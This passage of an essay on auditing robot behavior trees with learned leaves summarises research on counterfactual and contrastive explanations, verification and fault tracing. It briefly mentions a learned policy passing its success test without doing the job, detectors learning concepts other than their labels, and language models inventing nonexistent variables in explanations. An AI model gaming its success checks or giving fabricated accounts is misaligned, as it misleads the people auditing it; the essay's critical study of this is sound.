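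Their method answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?", where A (the fact) happened and B (the foil) could have happened instead. An answer gives a reason for A and a change that would have led to B. In one of their examples, a robot running a memory exercise shows someone a sequence of symbols, the person repeats it wrongly, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

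### From a tree to a causal graph

The method needs a fuller record than the screw robot's log. As each node runs, the software stores its status, the action it chose if it had a choice, and every change to the state variables. These variables describe the situation and can include blackboard entries, sensor readings and estimates such as the frustration level. The software records each node execution as a separate time step, so it can later restore the situation in which any node ran.

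The program then builds a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Each node of the tree gets an execution variable, which is true if the node ran during the tick, and a status variable. An action node also gets a decision variable for the action it chose. A node that didn't run has the status Invalid. Many of the arrows follow from the rules of behavior trees:

- A node's status depends on whether it ran. An action's status also depends on its decision.
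- The status of a sequence or fallback depends on the statuses of its children.
- Whether a node runs depends on its parent if it is the leftmost child, and otherwise on the status of the sibling to its left.

These rules don't cover how the leaves depend on the world, so an engineer has to specify this. For each leaf, she lists the state variables it reads, the ones it can change, and the actions it can choose from. She also supplies a state model, a causal graph of how the state variables affect one another. In the memory exercise, for example, the person's attention and confusion affect their engagement.

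One leaf may change a variable that a later leaf reads, so the graph contains a copy of each variable for each stage of the tick. A leaf that reads and rewrites X has an arrow from X⁽⁰⁾ and an arrow to X⁽¹⁾, which keeps the graph free of loops.

The program runs a leaf again with altered inputs to determine what the leaf would have returned in a different situation, so the engineer doesn't have to write formulas for what the leaves do.

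### Searching for reasons

To answer a question, the program restores the recorded situation and discards every variable that couldn't have affected the one being asked about. It then changes the remaining variables one at a time, trying each of their other possible values. For each change, it cuts the arrows leading into the changed variable, so that nothing else can reset it, and recalculates everything downstream. Causality researchers write this operation as Do(X = x). If a change produces the foil, the variable's original value counts as a reason for the fact.

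If no single change leads to the foil, the program tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a set limit. It stops at the smallest number of changes that works and returns every explanation of that size.

Love and colleagues demonstrate this on a tree with three leaves and four true-or-false state variables:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── L0    condition: reads a
│   └── L1    action: reads a and c, can change b
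└── L2        action: reads d, can change b
```

L0 returns Success if a is true and Failure otherwise. Suppose a is false, and someone asks why L0 returned Failure and not Success. Only four variables could have affected its status: a, and whether the fallback, the sequence and L0 ran. If any of these three nodes hadn't run, L0's status would have been Invalid, not Success. The program therefore returns one explanation, that L0 failed because a was false and would have succeeded if a had been true.

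In this example, c is true only if a and b are both true. When all three are false and someone asks why c is false, changing a or b alone would not make c true, so the program tries pairs and returns "a was false and b was false". The variable d is always the opposite of b. If someone asks why L2 chose one action over another, the program gives both "d was true" and "b was false" as reasons. Without the arrow from b to d in the state model, it would have missed b.

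### Why the screw robot asked for help

A reader can run the same search by hand on the screw robot. Love and colleagues' method covers ordinary sequences and fallbacks but not decorators. They don't discuss sequences with memory, but that doesn't matter for an attempt that ends within one tick, because a sequence with memory then behaves like an ordinary one.

Suppose for now that "Screw visible?" is a perfect check, that a grasp always works if there is a screw, and that a state variable records whether the tray contains one. The tray is empty, "Screw visible?" returns Failure, and the robot asks for help. The technician's question becomes "Why did the sequence return Failure and not Success?" These are some of the changes the program would try:

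| Change | What would follow | Sequence returns |
|---|---|---|
| The tray contains a screw | The robot detects it, grasps it and confirms the grip | Success |
| "Screw visible?" returns Success | The gripper closes on nothing, and "Screw held?" returns Failure | Failure |
| "Screw held?" returns Success | Nothing, because the sequence has already stopped at "Screw visible?" | Failure |
| "Screw visible?" doesn't run | The sequence never gets a result from its first child | Invalid |

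Only putting a screw in the tray leads to the foil, so the explanation is that the tray was empty.

Now suppose there was a screw and the detector missed it. If "Screw visible?" had returned Success, the robot would have grasped the screw and the sequence would have succeeded. The sequence failed because the detector returned Failure. The robot's log contains the same four lines in both cases, but the correct explanations differ.

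The difference comes entirely from the variable that records what was in the tray, and the screw robot has no such variable. If the engineer set it from the detector's output, the program would give an empty tray as the cause every time the detector found no screw, just like the speech module described earlier. A scale under the tray would be a better source.

### Tests in simulation

Love and colleagues tested whether the search finds a cause they had planted. They ran a tree once, changed one state variable, and ran it again. If the tree's behavior changed, the program had to explain the first difference between the two runs. It passed if the altered variable appeared anywhere in its explanations.

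The first test used 450 randomly generated combinations of a tree with two to eight leaves and a state model with four to twelve true-or-false variables. These gave 1,800 comparisons. In 1,113 of them, changing a variable made no difference, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, the explanations always included the altered variable. Every search took less than half a second.

For a more realistic test, they simulated the memory exercise with a tree of 33 nodes, 18 of them leaves, and 26 state variables. The resulting causal graph had 177 nodes and 406 arrows. They compared a typical simulated user with four altered ones, 50 times each. Behavior differed in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the program again found the altered variable every time.

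| Simulated user | Comparisons that differed | Average number of explanations | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly frustrated | 47 of 50 | 1.13 | 7 |
| No attention | 50 of 50 | 11.22 | 21 |
| Slow to react | 49 of 50 | 7.31 | 37 |
| No memory | 50 of 50 | 18.64 | 37 |

These perfect scores are not very surprising, because the state model matched the simulator's rules and the runs contained no uncontrolled randomness. Changing the altered variable back should therefore restore the original behavior, and the search tries every allowed value. The tests are useful evidence that the program builds its graph correctly and runs quickly, but they can't show how well it would do with an engineer's imperfect model of a real person.

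A pass also doesn't depend on how many other explanations the program returns. All of them are valid under the model, but someone who receives 37 still has to decide which one matters. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the explanations, for example by the probability of the alternative situations, or having a language model summarize them. They didn't test any explanations on people.

### Language models given the same information

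A language model can answer the same questions without a causal graph. Love and colleagues tried this with phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both run on their own computer. They gave the models descriptions of the tree, its leaves and the state model, the complete record of the run, and examples of correct explanations. They used one prompt to request a single reason and another to request several reasons with their counterfactuals.

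| Model and prompt | Found the altered variable | Explanations using nonexistent variables |
|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Some of the nonexistent variables had names close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "CompletionStatus", had no counterpart in the tree or the state model. The language models were also slower, averaging 2 to 24 seconds per explanation, compared with about half a second for the search.

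The comparison is somewhat unfair to a model that may give only one reason, because the model can choose a valid reason other than the altered variable. When DeepSeek-R1 gave one reason, that reason was valid 59% of the time. This is still far too low for an audit, because an auditor could not easily tell which fluent explanations were wrong.

Both models were small, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that a single long prompt probably doesn't get the best results from a language model. They expect invented facts to remain a problem even if several models divide up the work. They didn't test larger or newer models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what those could do. A stronger model would still have the same record to work from, and if the record didn't show what was in the tray, the model would have to guess.

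### Asking for a contrast

Naming a foil can make an explanation much shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies this in belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs organized around beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for achieving them. Their goal-plan trees resemble behavior trees, with actions as leaves and goals above them. The agent achieves a goal by carrying out either all of the goal's branches or one that it selects.

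In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can also go to Ann's office if she is there, or to a shop if it has money. The agent gets its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
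- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts of the explanation remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The rest would apply whichever card it used. Winikoff's method removes the goals that the fact and the foil share and keeps what is relevant to where they diverge. If the person doesn't name a foil, the method combines the answers for all the possible ones. In tests on 1,000 random trees, contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

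Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, about why an agent did one thing rather than another, from counterfactual questions, about what would happen in a hypothetical case. Love and colleagues' method answers contrastive questions with counterfactuals. Winikoff's method doesn't calculate what would have happened, so it needs no model of the world beyond the conditions in the tree. It also can't find a cause that is missing from the tree.

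Unlike Love and colleagues, Winikoff tested explanations on people. The analysis covers 104 of 161 online responses and excludes people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

People trusted both the pancake robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. The median trust rating on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. When participants compared the explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

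Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who were given no explanation. Winikoff speculates that the explanations may have been too long or complex.

A badly chosen foil may also have caused trouble. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what participants wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting people name the foil themselves. The screw robot's technician would need to name it too, because "instead of picking up a screw" and "instead of looking again" call for different answers.

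The study's main limitation for an audit is that participants rated their own trust and understanding. Both systems were trustworthy, so more trust was a good result. The study doesn't show whether a contrastive explanation would help anyone notice a fault or identify its cause, which LeMasurier and colleagues did measure in their experiment with staged failures.

### When a leaf reads a camera image

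Love and colleagues' method depends on four conditions. A leaf must always give the same result for the same inputs, and the engineer must have listed everything it reads and changes. The program must be able to run the leaf again, and each variable must have few enough possible values to try. Simple hand-written leaves can often meet all four conditions. The screw robot's real "Screw visible?" leaf is a neural detector that reads a camera image, and it meets only some of them.

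If the builder has saved the image and the network's weights, an engineer can usually rerun the detector on that image and should get the same result. If the network also uses random numbers, she needs the seed, the starting value from which the software generates them. Love and colleagues did something similar in the memory exercise, where two of the state variables are seeds for random variation in the user's answers. Saving these inputs therefore makes much of the randomness inside a learned leaf reproducible.

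Fixing a learned policy's random seed doesn't remove randomness in the world. Suppose the detector missed a screw, and the technician asks whether the robot would have picked it up if the detector had found it. To answer, the program has to work out what the "Grasp screw" leaf would have done, although that leaf never ran. With a fixed seed, the policy might always choose the same one of its eight grasps, but the screw could still slip. Even if the engineer tried the grasp on the real robot, she would get the result of a new attempt, which could differ from what would have happened the first time.

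The honest answer to a counterfactual question would be a probability. Love and colleagues say the method's biggest limitation is probably their assumption that everything is deterministic, and they suggest replacing fixed values with probability distributions. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026), by the same three researchers, lists noise and uncertainty among the challenges of explaining robots that interact with people.

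The engineer can list the leaf's input as "camera image", but the technician cares about screws, lamps and dirty lenses. The state model would need arrows from each of these to the image and a way to calculate the new image after a change, which amounts to a realistic simulation of the tray and the camera. The worked example above avoided this problem by assuming that a screw in the tray always makes "Screw visible?" return Success, but the real detector misses one screw in twenty.

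An incomplete list can hide a cause. In the version of the robot with a hidden "help requested" flag, whenever the flag is set, "Screw visible?" returns Failure without running the detector. If the engineer doesn't list the flag among the leaf's inputs, the search will never return it as a reason. Love and colleagues show the same effect in their small example by leaving out a variable that one of the leaves can change.

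Keeping the number of possible values small is the hardest condition to meet. With N variables that each have R alternative values, there are C(N, D) × Rᴰ ways to change D of them at once, where C(N, D) is the number of ways to choose D variables from N. The largest search in the memory exercise tried 545 changes. A small gray image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels allows 2.55 million changes to a single pixel and more than 3 trillion to a pair, and a screw would cover many more than two pixels.

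Love and colleagues divide continuous variables, such as frustration, into a limited number of values to keep the search manageable. That helps less with an image, because even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 50 million pairs to try.

A cleverer search might still find a small set of pixels that would have changed the detector's result. The explanation "'Screw visible?' returned Failure because these 300 pixels had these values" would then be true, but the technician couldn't use it. Changing some pixels would probably also make the detector report a screw in an empty tray, so she could get the same kind of explanation whether or not there was a screw to find. The altered image might also be one that no camera would take. Love and colleagues say their method doesn't check whether the changes it proposes are plausible.

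A useful reason would concern something a person can recognize and change, such as "The lamp was reflecting off the screw, and the detector would have found it with the lamp off." The tree, the log and the list of inputs don't contain such a reason. Someone has to think of the lamp, produce an image of the same tray without the reflection, and run the detector on it.

The engineer could instead prevent the program from changing the image directly, as Love and colleagues do with the symbol sequences in the memory exercise. Without a model of how the image comes about, the explanation for a missed screw would then end at "'Screw visible?' returned Failure", which is correct but which the technician could already read in the log.

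The method has a similar limit with questions about the grasp. Someone can ask why the robot chose its third grasp and not its fifth, but the policy uses all eight grasps equally often, so the only reason might be the random seed, which the program is not allowed to change. Winikoff's method explains a choice between available options as a preference, but a designer has to write those options into the tree, and these eight grasps are inside a network.

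### A separate explainer for each component

One way around these limits is to explain each component with a technique that suits it. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) did this for a home-assistance robot in *HEXAR*. They adapted the causal method to a skill in which the robot finds a person and asks for help. They used language models to explain the robot's planning and navigation, and a fixed template to explain its speech. For its pizza-recommending skill, a classifier trained on recipes, they used LIME, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they mattered to a decision.

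The researchers staged 20 situations, such as blocking the robot's path or having someone refuse to help, and varied the instructions and questions to produce 180 test cases. The system identified the root cause in 97% of them, compared with 73% for a single language model, phi4, that received all the same information. False statements appeared in 7% of the system's explanations and 28% of phi4's. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them, but the robot's users didn't take part.

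Dividing the work helps only if each component has an explanation that people can use. LIME suits the pizza recommender, whose inputs are ingredients, because the explanation can name the most important ingredient. It is less suited to the screw detector, whose inputs are pixels.

The system must also use the right explainer. In *HEXAR*, if a skill has failed, a selector automatically picks the explainer for that skill. If the screw robot used the same rule and its detector reported a screw in an empty tray, the selector would pick the explainer for "Screw held?", because only that leaf would have returned Failure. The detector's mistake would then go unexplained.

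## How much of the behavior the tree determines

The third premise in the argument for auditability is that the tree determines the behavior that matters. Every tree determines some of the behavior, whether its leaves contain ten lines of code or a billion weights.

### What holds for any leaves

Within each attempt, the screw robot always runs "Screw visible?" before "Grasp screw". It starts a grasp only after the detector has returned Success, and it asks for help only after something in the sequence has returned Failure. Retraining the detector or the grasping policy can't change any of this.

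*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* derives such facts from the states in which each node returns Success (S), Failure (F) or Running (R). If a sequence has children 1 and 2, its own regions are:

```
S₀ = S₁ ∩ S₂
F₀ = F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂)
R₀ = R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂)
```

Here ∩ means "and" and ∪ means "or", so the second line means that the sequence fails if its first child fails, or if the first succeeds and the second fails. Swapping S and F gives the rules for a fallback. Applying these rules through the whole tree divides the possible states into operating regions, one for each leaf. In any state, either exactly one leaf controls the robot or the whole tree has finished.

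The tree determines how the regions of the state space combine, but the borders between them depend on the leaves. "Grasp screw" runs in the states where the detector returns Success, and the detector's weights determine which camera images produce that result. Retraining the detector therefore moves the border without changing the diagram.

The guarantees also have conditions. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a program that checks behavior trees, including those with neural networks in their leaves, against formal specifications. In their model, one node is active at a time, and each node runs at most once per tick. They assume that every node returns immediately and that the world doesn't change during a tick. A vision-language model that needs four seconds to judge a picture would have to return Running until it finished. If it held up the tick instead,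 the robot would go four seconds without rechecking anything, including whether it was safe to continue.

Memory can also break the order a reader expects. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a published tree for a drone that should land when its battery becomes critical, and their program found a case in which it doesn't. A node with memory resumes the navigation task it was already running, so the tick skips the battery checks. The tree's original specification had no battery requirement, so the earlier tool didn't check for this fault. Parallel nodes weaken the guarantee that only one leaf is active at a time. One leaf may be driving the wheels while another moves the arm, and the log then lists both as active.

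With the right leaves around it, a network can even be part of a system that is provably safe. Sprague and Ögren use this arrangement:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Safe?               condition
│   └── Emergency control   action: hand-written
├── Fallback
│   ├── Time left?          condition
│   └── Reliable control    action: hand-written
└── Learned control         action: neural network
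```

If the system comes too close to danger, the emergency controller takes over and moves it well clear. If the network takes too long, the reliable controller completes the task. The proof requires that the emergency controller keeps the system out of danger, and that the reliable one reaches the goal in a limited time without triggering the emergency controller. It also requires a limit on how far the system can move in one step, so that it can't jump across the safety margin, but otherwise places no restrictions on what the network does.

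They tested this on a simulated cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright. The network alone took 10.25 seconds, almost exactly the time of the optimal solution. The hand-written controller took 20.16 seconds and the combined tree 14.79, so adding the guarantee made the network's solution about 4.5 seconds slower. The guarantee covers how far the cart may stray and that the pole ends up upright, but not how the network swings it. It also depends on "Safe?" reading the cart's position correctly. If a learned detector performed that check, the proof would have to assume the detector was right.

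### Tracing a fault to a leaf

These guarantees help an auditor narrow down a fault. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* gives three basic reasons for a robot to change what it is doing: it succeeded, it failed, or something happened that made the activity inappropriate. If the log has a status for every node that ran, the auditor can see which reason applied to each change.

Once she suspects a leaf, she can test it alone, for example by showing the detector a thousand pictures of trays without moving the arm. If it does badly, an engineer can replace it with a better one without changing the rest of the tree, because the new detector only has to return the same kinds of status. This is the best case for the premise, and the screw detector comes close to it.

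Blame is harder to assign when components depend on the quality of each other's output. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a photo-captioning system with three learned components. A detector listed the objects it found, a language model wrote possible captions from the list, and a third component picked the best match. The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a low score, the language model had produced an implausible sentence, and the third component had picked it anyway. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses the same caption and finds it hard to blame any single component.

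Nushi and colleagues had people correct each component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Fixing the detector improved the system by 18%, fixing the language model by 3%, and fixing the final choice of caption by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the final choice. Some corrections made captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model gave a low probability to such a bear and produced a caption about a person instead.

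Behavior trees are less prone to this when their leaves exchange only statuses, but sharing data through the blackboard can make two leaves just as dependent on each other. Suppose the screw detector writes the screw's position to the blackboard, always 3 millimeters too far left, and the grasping policy has learned in training to reach 3 millimeters to the right of that position. If an engineer corrects the detector, the grasps start to miss. The log will show a Failure from "Screw held?", and the grasping policy will appear to be at fault, even though nobody has changed it.

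Sometimes a tree performs poorly even though no leaf is at fault. *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (Kartašev and Ögren, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to leave one room and reach an object in the next. One leaf takes the shortest way out and another takes the shortest way to the object, so both would pass any test of their own task. But if the agent starts in the lower half of the first room, it leaves by the lower door, which is 11 steps from the object. The upper door is 2 steps from the object, and leaving by it would have made the whole trip shorter.

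Their remedy is to change the reward used to train the first leaf. On the step that crosses into the second leaf's region, the first leaf receives its usual reward plus γv(s′), where v(s′) is the expected total future reward once the second leaf takes over in state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Under certain assumptions, the two leaves together are then optimal.

The drawback is that the first leaf now suits a particular successor. If the agent has to fetch a different object, a leaf trained for the original object may choose the wrong door. Kartašev and Ögren suggest giving the leaf information about what comes next or, where that is unknown, training it on a weighted average of the likely successors. Either way, an engineer who replaces one leaf may have to retrain the one before it, and an auditor may have to repeat tests on leaves that nobody meant to change.

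### The same tree with different behavior

Serbinowska and colleagues modeled a drone whose behavior tree relies on a neural network to choose its moves. The drone moves on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The tree requests a new goal when the drone has reached the last one, and otherwise has the network choose the next move. They trained two networks for this leaf of the tree. One gave the right move for all of its training examples and the other for 99.95% of them.

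The two drones have the same behavior tree but different networks. A verification program proved that neither drone ever enters an obstacle, and that the drone with the first network always reaches its goal unless the goal is inside an obstacle. The drone with the second network could get stuck forever because the network kept choosing a move that made no progress.

A tree can determine even less than this. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that it is possible to reduce an entire tree to a single action, though this gives up most of the benefits of using one. For the screw robot, the result would be:

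```
Handle screw tray     action: learned policy
```

This tree is unambiguous, and all the guarantees still hold. The log correctly records the active leaf at every moment, and an auditor can trace every fault to "Handle screw tray".

A tree with more nodes can be just as empty. Biggar and colleagues describe a list of rules of the form "if the state machine would do A, do A; if it would do B, do B". Replacing the state machine with a neural network gives a tree like this:

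```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Would the network grasp?
│   └── Grasp screw
└── Sequence
    ├── Would the network ask for help?
    └── Ask for help
```

Biggar and colleagues call their list unreadable because its structure shows nothing about the order of the robot's actions. This tree is readable in a looser sense, because anyone can tell that it prescribes whatever the network would do. Its log also gives a true reason for every action, but the reason doesn't explain why the network would take that action. For example, the log shows that "Grasp screw" ran because "Would the network grasp?" returned Success.

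### Measuring what the record settles

The original screw robot lies between these extremes and a tree whose leaves are all simple code. A small calculation can illustrate where, though it is not an established test. It measures an observer's uncertainty, before and after reading the statuses in the log, about the robot's first action after the visibility check.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The robot has nine possible first actions. It asks for help with probability 0.135, and it uses each of the eight grasps with probability 0.865 / 8, or about 0.108. The total uncertainty has two parts:

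```
Grasp or ask for help:  −0.865 log₂ 0.865 − 0.135 log₂ 0.135 ≈ 0.57 bits
Which of the 8 grasps:   0.865 × log₂ 8 = 0.865 × 3          ≈ 2.60 bits
Total:                                                        ≈ 3.17 bits
```

The status of "Screw visible?" determines the first part, which is 0.57 of the 3.17 bits, or about 18%. The second part stays undetermined because the log contains the same lines for every grasp. For "Handle screw tray", the share would be zero if the leaf returned Running at first regardless of what it was doing.

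This figure can easily mislead because it measures how much the behavior varies without accounting for how much the differences matter. If the eight grasps differ only by a few degrees at the wrist, hardly anyone needs the missing 2.60 bits, while the technician needs the 0.57 bits to know whether she has to get up. But if one grasp swings the arm toward a person beside the table, knowing which grasp the robot chose could matter more than anything else in the log.

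The share also depends on how finely the actions are divided. If the policy chose among 800 slightly different grasps with equal probability, the record would determine about 6% of the behavior. If it always used the same grasp, the record would determine 100%, although the network would be no easier to understand. The rule list would also reach 100% if it had a separate condition and action for each grasp. The measure is more useful if someone first decides which differences matter, such as whether the arm stays above the tray, and counts only those.

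### Hand-written leaves are hidden too

A defender of behavior trees could correctly reply that the diagram never shows what is inside a leaf, learned or not. *Learning and Executing Re-usable Behaviour Trees from Natural Language Instruction* (2021) describes an ordinary navigation leaf that returns Running while the robot is planning a route, driving, or both. The vehicle manufacturer's team that Ghzouli and colleagues worked with chose to keep the arm's path planning out of the tree. On the drone, the network replaced A*, a standard route-finding algorithm whose workings the tree hadn't shown either.

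An auditor can learn more from reading a hand-written leaf than from reading a learned one. Sprague and Ögren's hand-written pendulum controller is mostly one formula, in which each term responds to something such as the pole's angle or the cart's speed. The auditor can see that the formula divides by the cosine of the angle, which is zero when the pole is horizontal, so the computed force could become very large, and that the next line limits it. Their network does the same job with three layers of 50 units, or about 5,400 numbers. None of those numbers relates specifically to horizontal poles, so the auditor would have to test the network at different angles to see what it does.

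Reading code also has limits. Few reviewers would see from the formula that the hand-written controller always gets the pole upright, a claim that rests on a published mathematical proof. Motion planners can run to many thousands of lines, and some try random movements until they find a path, so the same request can produce different motions. Manufacturers often supply sensor drivers without the source code. If "Screw held?" relies on such a driver, an auditor has to test it from outside, much as she would a network.

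Some networks have so few possible inputs that an auditor can check them all. Each drone network takes four whole numbers as input, which give the positions of the drone and its goal. Serbinowska and colleagues ran each network on all 10,000 combinations and stored its choices in a table, which their program then checked along with the tree. An auditor with that table doesn't need to understand the weights. Nobody could make such a table for the screw detector, because there are far too many possible camera images.

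So learned and hand-written leaves differ in degree. For the screw robot the difference is large, because an auditor can read most of what "Ask for help" does but almost nothing about how the detector recognizes a screw.

### How much to put in one leaf

Colledanchise and Ögren advise designers to use a single leaf when the parts of a behavior always occur in the same combination. They advise using a subtree if some of those parts could be reused elsewhere in the tree, or if the robot may need to repeat some of them when things change. For example, "sit" and "stand" are single actions for a humanoid robot, while an assembly task divides into picking up, assembling and placing an object.

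By this advice, "Grasp screw" should probably stay a single leaf, since reaching, closing the fingers and lifting always go together. If the leaf is hand-written, an auditor loses little, because she can find the three steps in the code. But if one learned policy does all three, the tree shows her only when the movement starts and ends.

Leaves may well become larger. *CABTO* notes that most methods for generating trees take the leaves' control policies as given. Those policies now include vision-language-action models, which are built from large models trained on images and text, and which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As these models handle longer tasks, designers will be tempted to replace a whole branch with one leaf, bringing the tree closer to a single leaf such as "Handle screw tray".

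A designer could instead split the grasp into "Choose grasp", which writes a number from 1 to 8 to the blackboard, and "Carry out grasp". If the log stored that number, the record would determine all 3.17 bits. An auditor could then find out whether most of the dropped screws came from the third grasp, though the reason for choosing that grasp would still be somewhere in the weights.

Finer leaves also have drawbacks. If the parts are learned separately, each needs its own training and its own definition of success. At each new border, one leaf can stop in a position from which the next one fails, a problem that Kartašev and Ögren note in earlier work on switching between controllers. Some practitioners surveyed by Ghzouli and colleagues complained that detailed trees need more data exchange between nodes and more routine code. Respondents split evenly, 43% to 43%, on whether too much detail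 makes a tree harder to change and maintain.

For an audit, the best place to divide a learned leaf is where something other than the network can check the result so far. It could be worth separating "Reach for screw" from "Close fingers", because the auditor can use the arm's joint sensors to confirm that the gripper has reached the intended position. Dividing the choice of wrist angle from the choice of finger width would add two lines to the log, but she couldn't use any sensor to judge either choice until the fingers had closed.

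## Whether a learned leaf does what its label says

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who name parts of their programs after what they hope those parts do. A researcher who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. He called the habit "wishful mnemonics". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later took up the phrase and listed the habit among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

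It is easy to try this on the screw robot:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence with memory
│   ├── C1
│   ├── A1
│   └── C2
└── A2
```

The robot behaves as before. A reader can still tell that A1 never starts until C1 has returned Success, and that A2 runs if anything in the sequence fails. But she can no longer tell that the robot has anything to do with screws, because she knew that only from the labels. Each label is a claim that needs evidence. She can check A2's label by reading its code and seeing that it sends a message. C1's code passes a picture to a network, so reading it won't help her much. She needs to know how often the network's output matches what is in the tray.

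### How often "Screw visible?" is right

The detector misses 5% of screws and reports one in 10% of empty trays. When 90% of attempts start with a screw in the tray, one in three of its Failures is therefore wrong, as the count over 1,000 attempts showed earlier. Its Successes are much more reliable:

```
Success:  0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865
          with an empty tray:   0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 1%
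```

A wrong Success at least leads to a Failure from "Screw held?", whereas nothing in the tree checks a wrong Failure.

Both error rates depend on how often someone refills the tray. Here they are for the same detector in four factories:

| Attempts with a screw in the tray | Failures that are wrong | Successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
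| 10% | 0.6% | 49% |

In the factory where trays are almost never empty, most Failures are cases where the detector missed a screw that was there. In the factory where trays are mostly empty, a Success is correct only slightly more than half the time. The detector is right in 94.5% of attempts in the second factory, but an auditor can't work out from that figure alone how likely a Success or a Failure is to be correct.

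### Modules that did each other's work

A screw detector normally learns from pictures that people have marked "screw" or "no screw", so there is fairly good reason to expect it to do what its label says. There is much less reason to expect this when the parts of a system learn only from whether the final result was right.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied this in neural module networks, which answer a question by running a small program made of learned parts, arranged as a tree. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of pictures, the program finds and counts the dogs, then finds them again, filters out those that aren't black, counts the rest, and compares the two numbers. The modules have names such as "find", "filter" and "count", and the program is easy to follow.

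The group supplied the correct program for every sentence, so any error had to come from the modules. They trained the modules on whether the final true-or-false answer was right. Experts then drew boxes in 536 examples around the objects each module should have picked out. The group scored the modules from 0 to 1 by how well their choices matched the experts' boxes. The highest attainable score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from boxes proposed by another network.

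| Version | Correct answers | Match with the experts' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network without modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules, with a flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a simpler "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" first trained on marked boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with irrelevant words also hidden from each module | 68.7% | 0.47 |

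The modules in the most accurate modular program hardly did what their names suggested. Its "count" module had direct access to the picture, so it didn't need "find" to locate anything. In one example, "find" produced meaningless output and "count" still returned the right number, three. In another version, "find" was supposed to locate llamas but selected none. The researchers guess that it was also using the word "eating" from the sentence, and so searched for llamas that were eating.

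Better labels lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points here, and even the best version reached only about half the attainable score. The group's second experiment, on questions about written passages, was more encouraging. When the group also trained some modules on the correct outputs for those modules, the modules' error fell from 11.2 to 6.5 on the group's measure, and the answers improved very slightly.

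These scores don't carry over to behavior trees, because designers often train each leaf separately and leaves pass each other much less information than these modules do. But if an engineer trained the screw detector and the grasping policy together, rewarding every screw picked up and penalizing every failed grasp, the detector could learn to return Success only for screws that the policy can pick up. The leaf "Screw visible?" would then return Failure for a screw lying in plain view in the corner of the tray, and "Screw easy to grasp?" would be a more accurate label. Training can also teach a policy to pass its success test without doing the job, as with the gripper that pinches the edge of the tray.

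### Right answers from wrong concepts

The names of learned concepts can also be wrong in a system whose reasoning is correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) examines systems in which a network outputs named concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into a decision. In its example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A car whose network labels every pedestrian as a red light will still stop whenever it should. If someone then puts the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

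The group calls this a reasoning shortcut and gives a way to count how many a task allows. Let g be the true facts, α(g) what the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a decision. Training can't tell a network with the right concepts from any other network for which

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)    for every g in the training data
```

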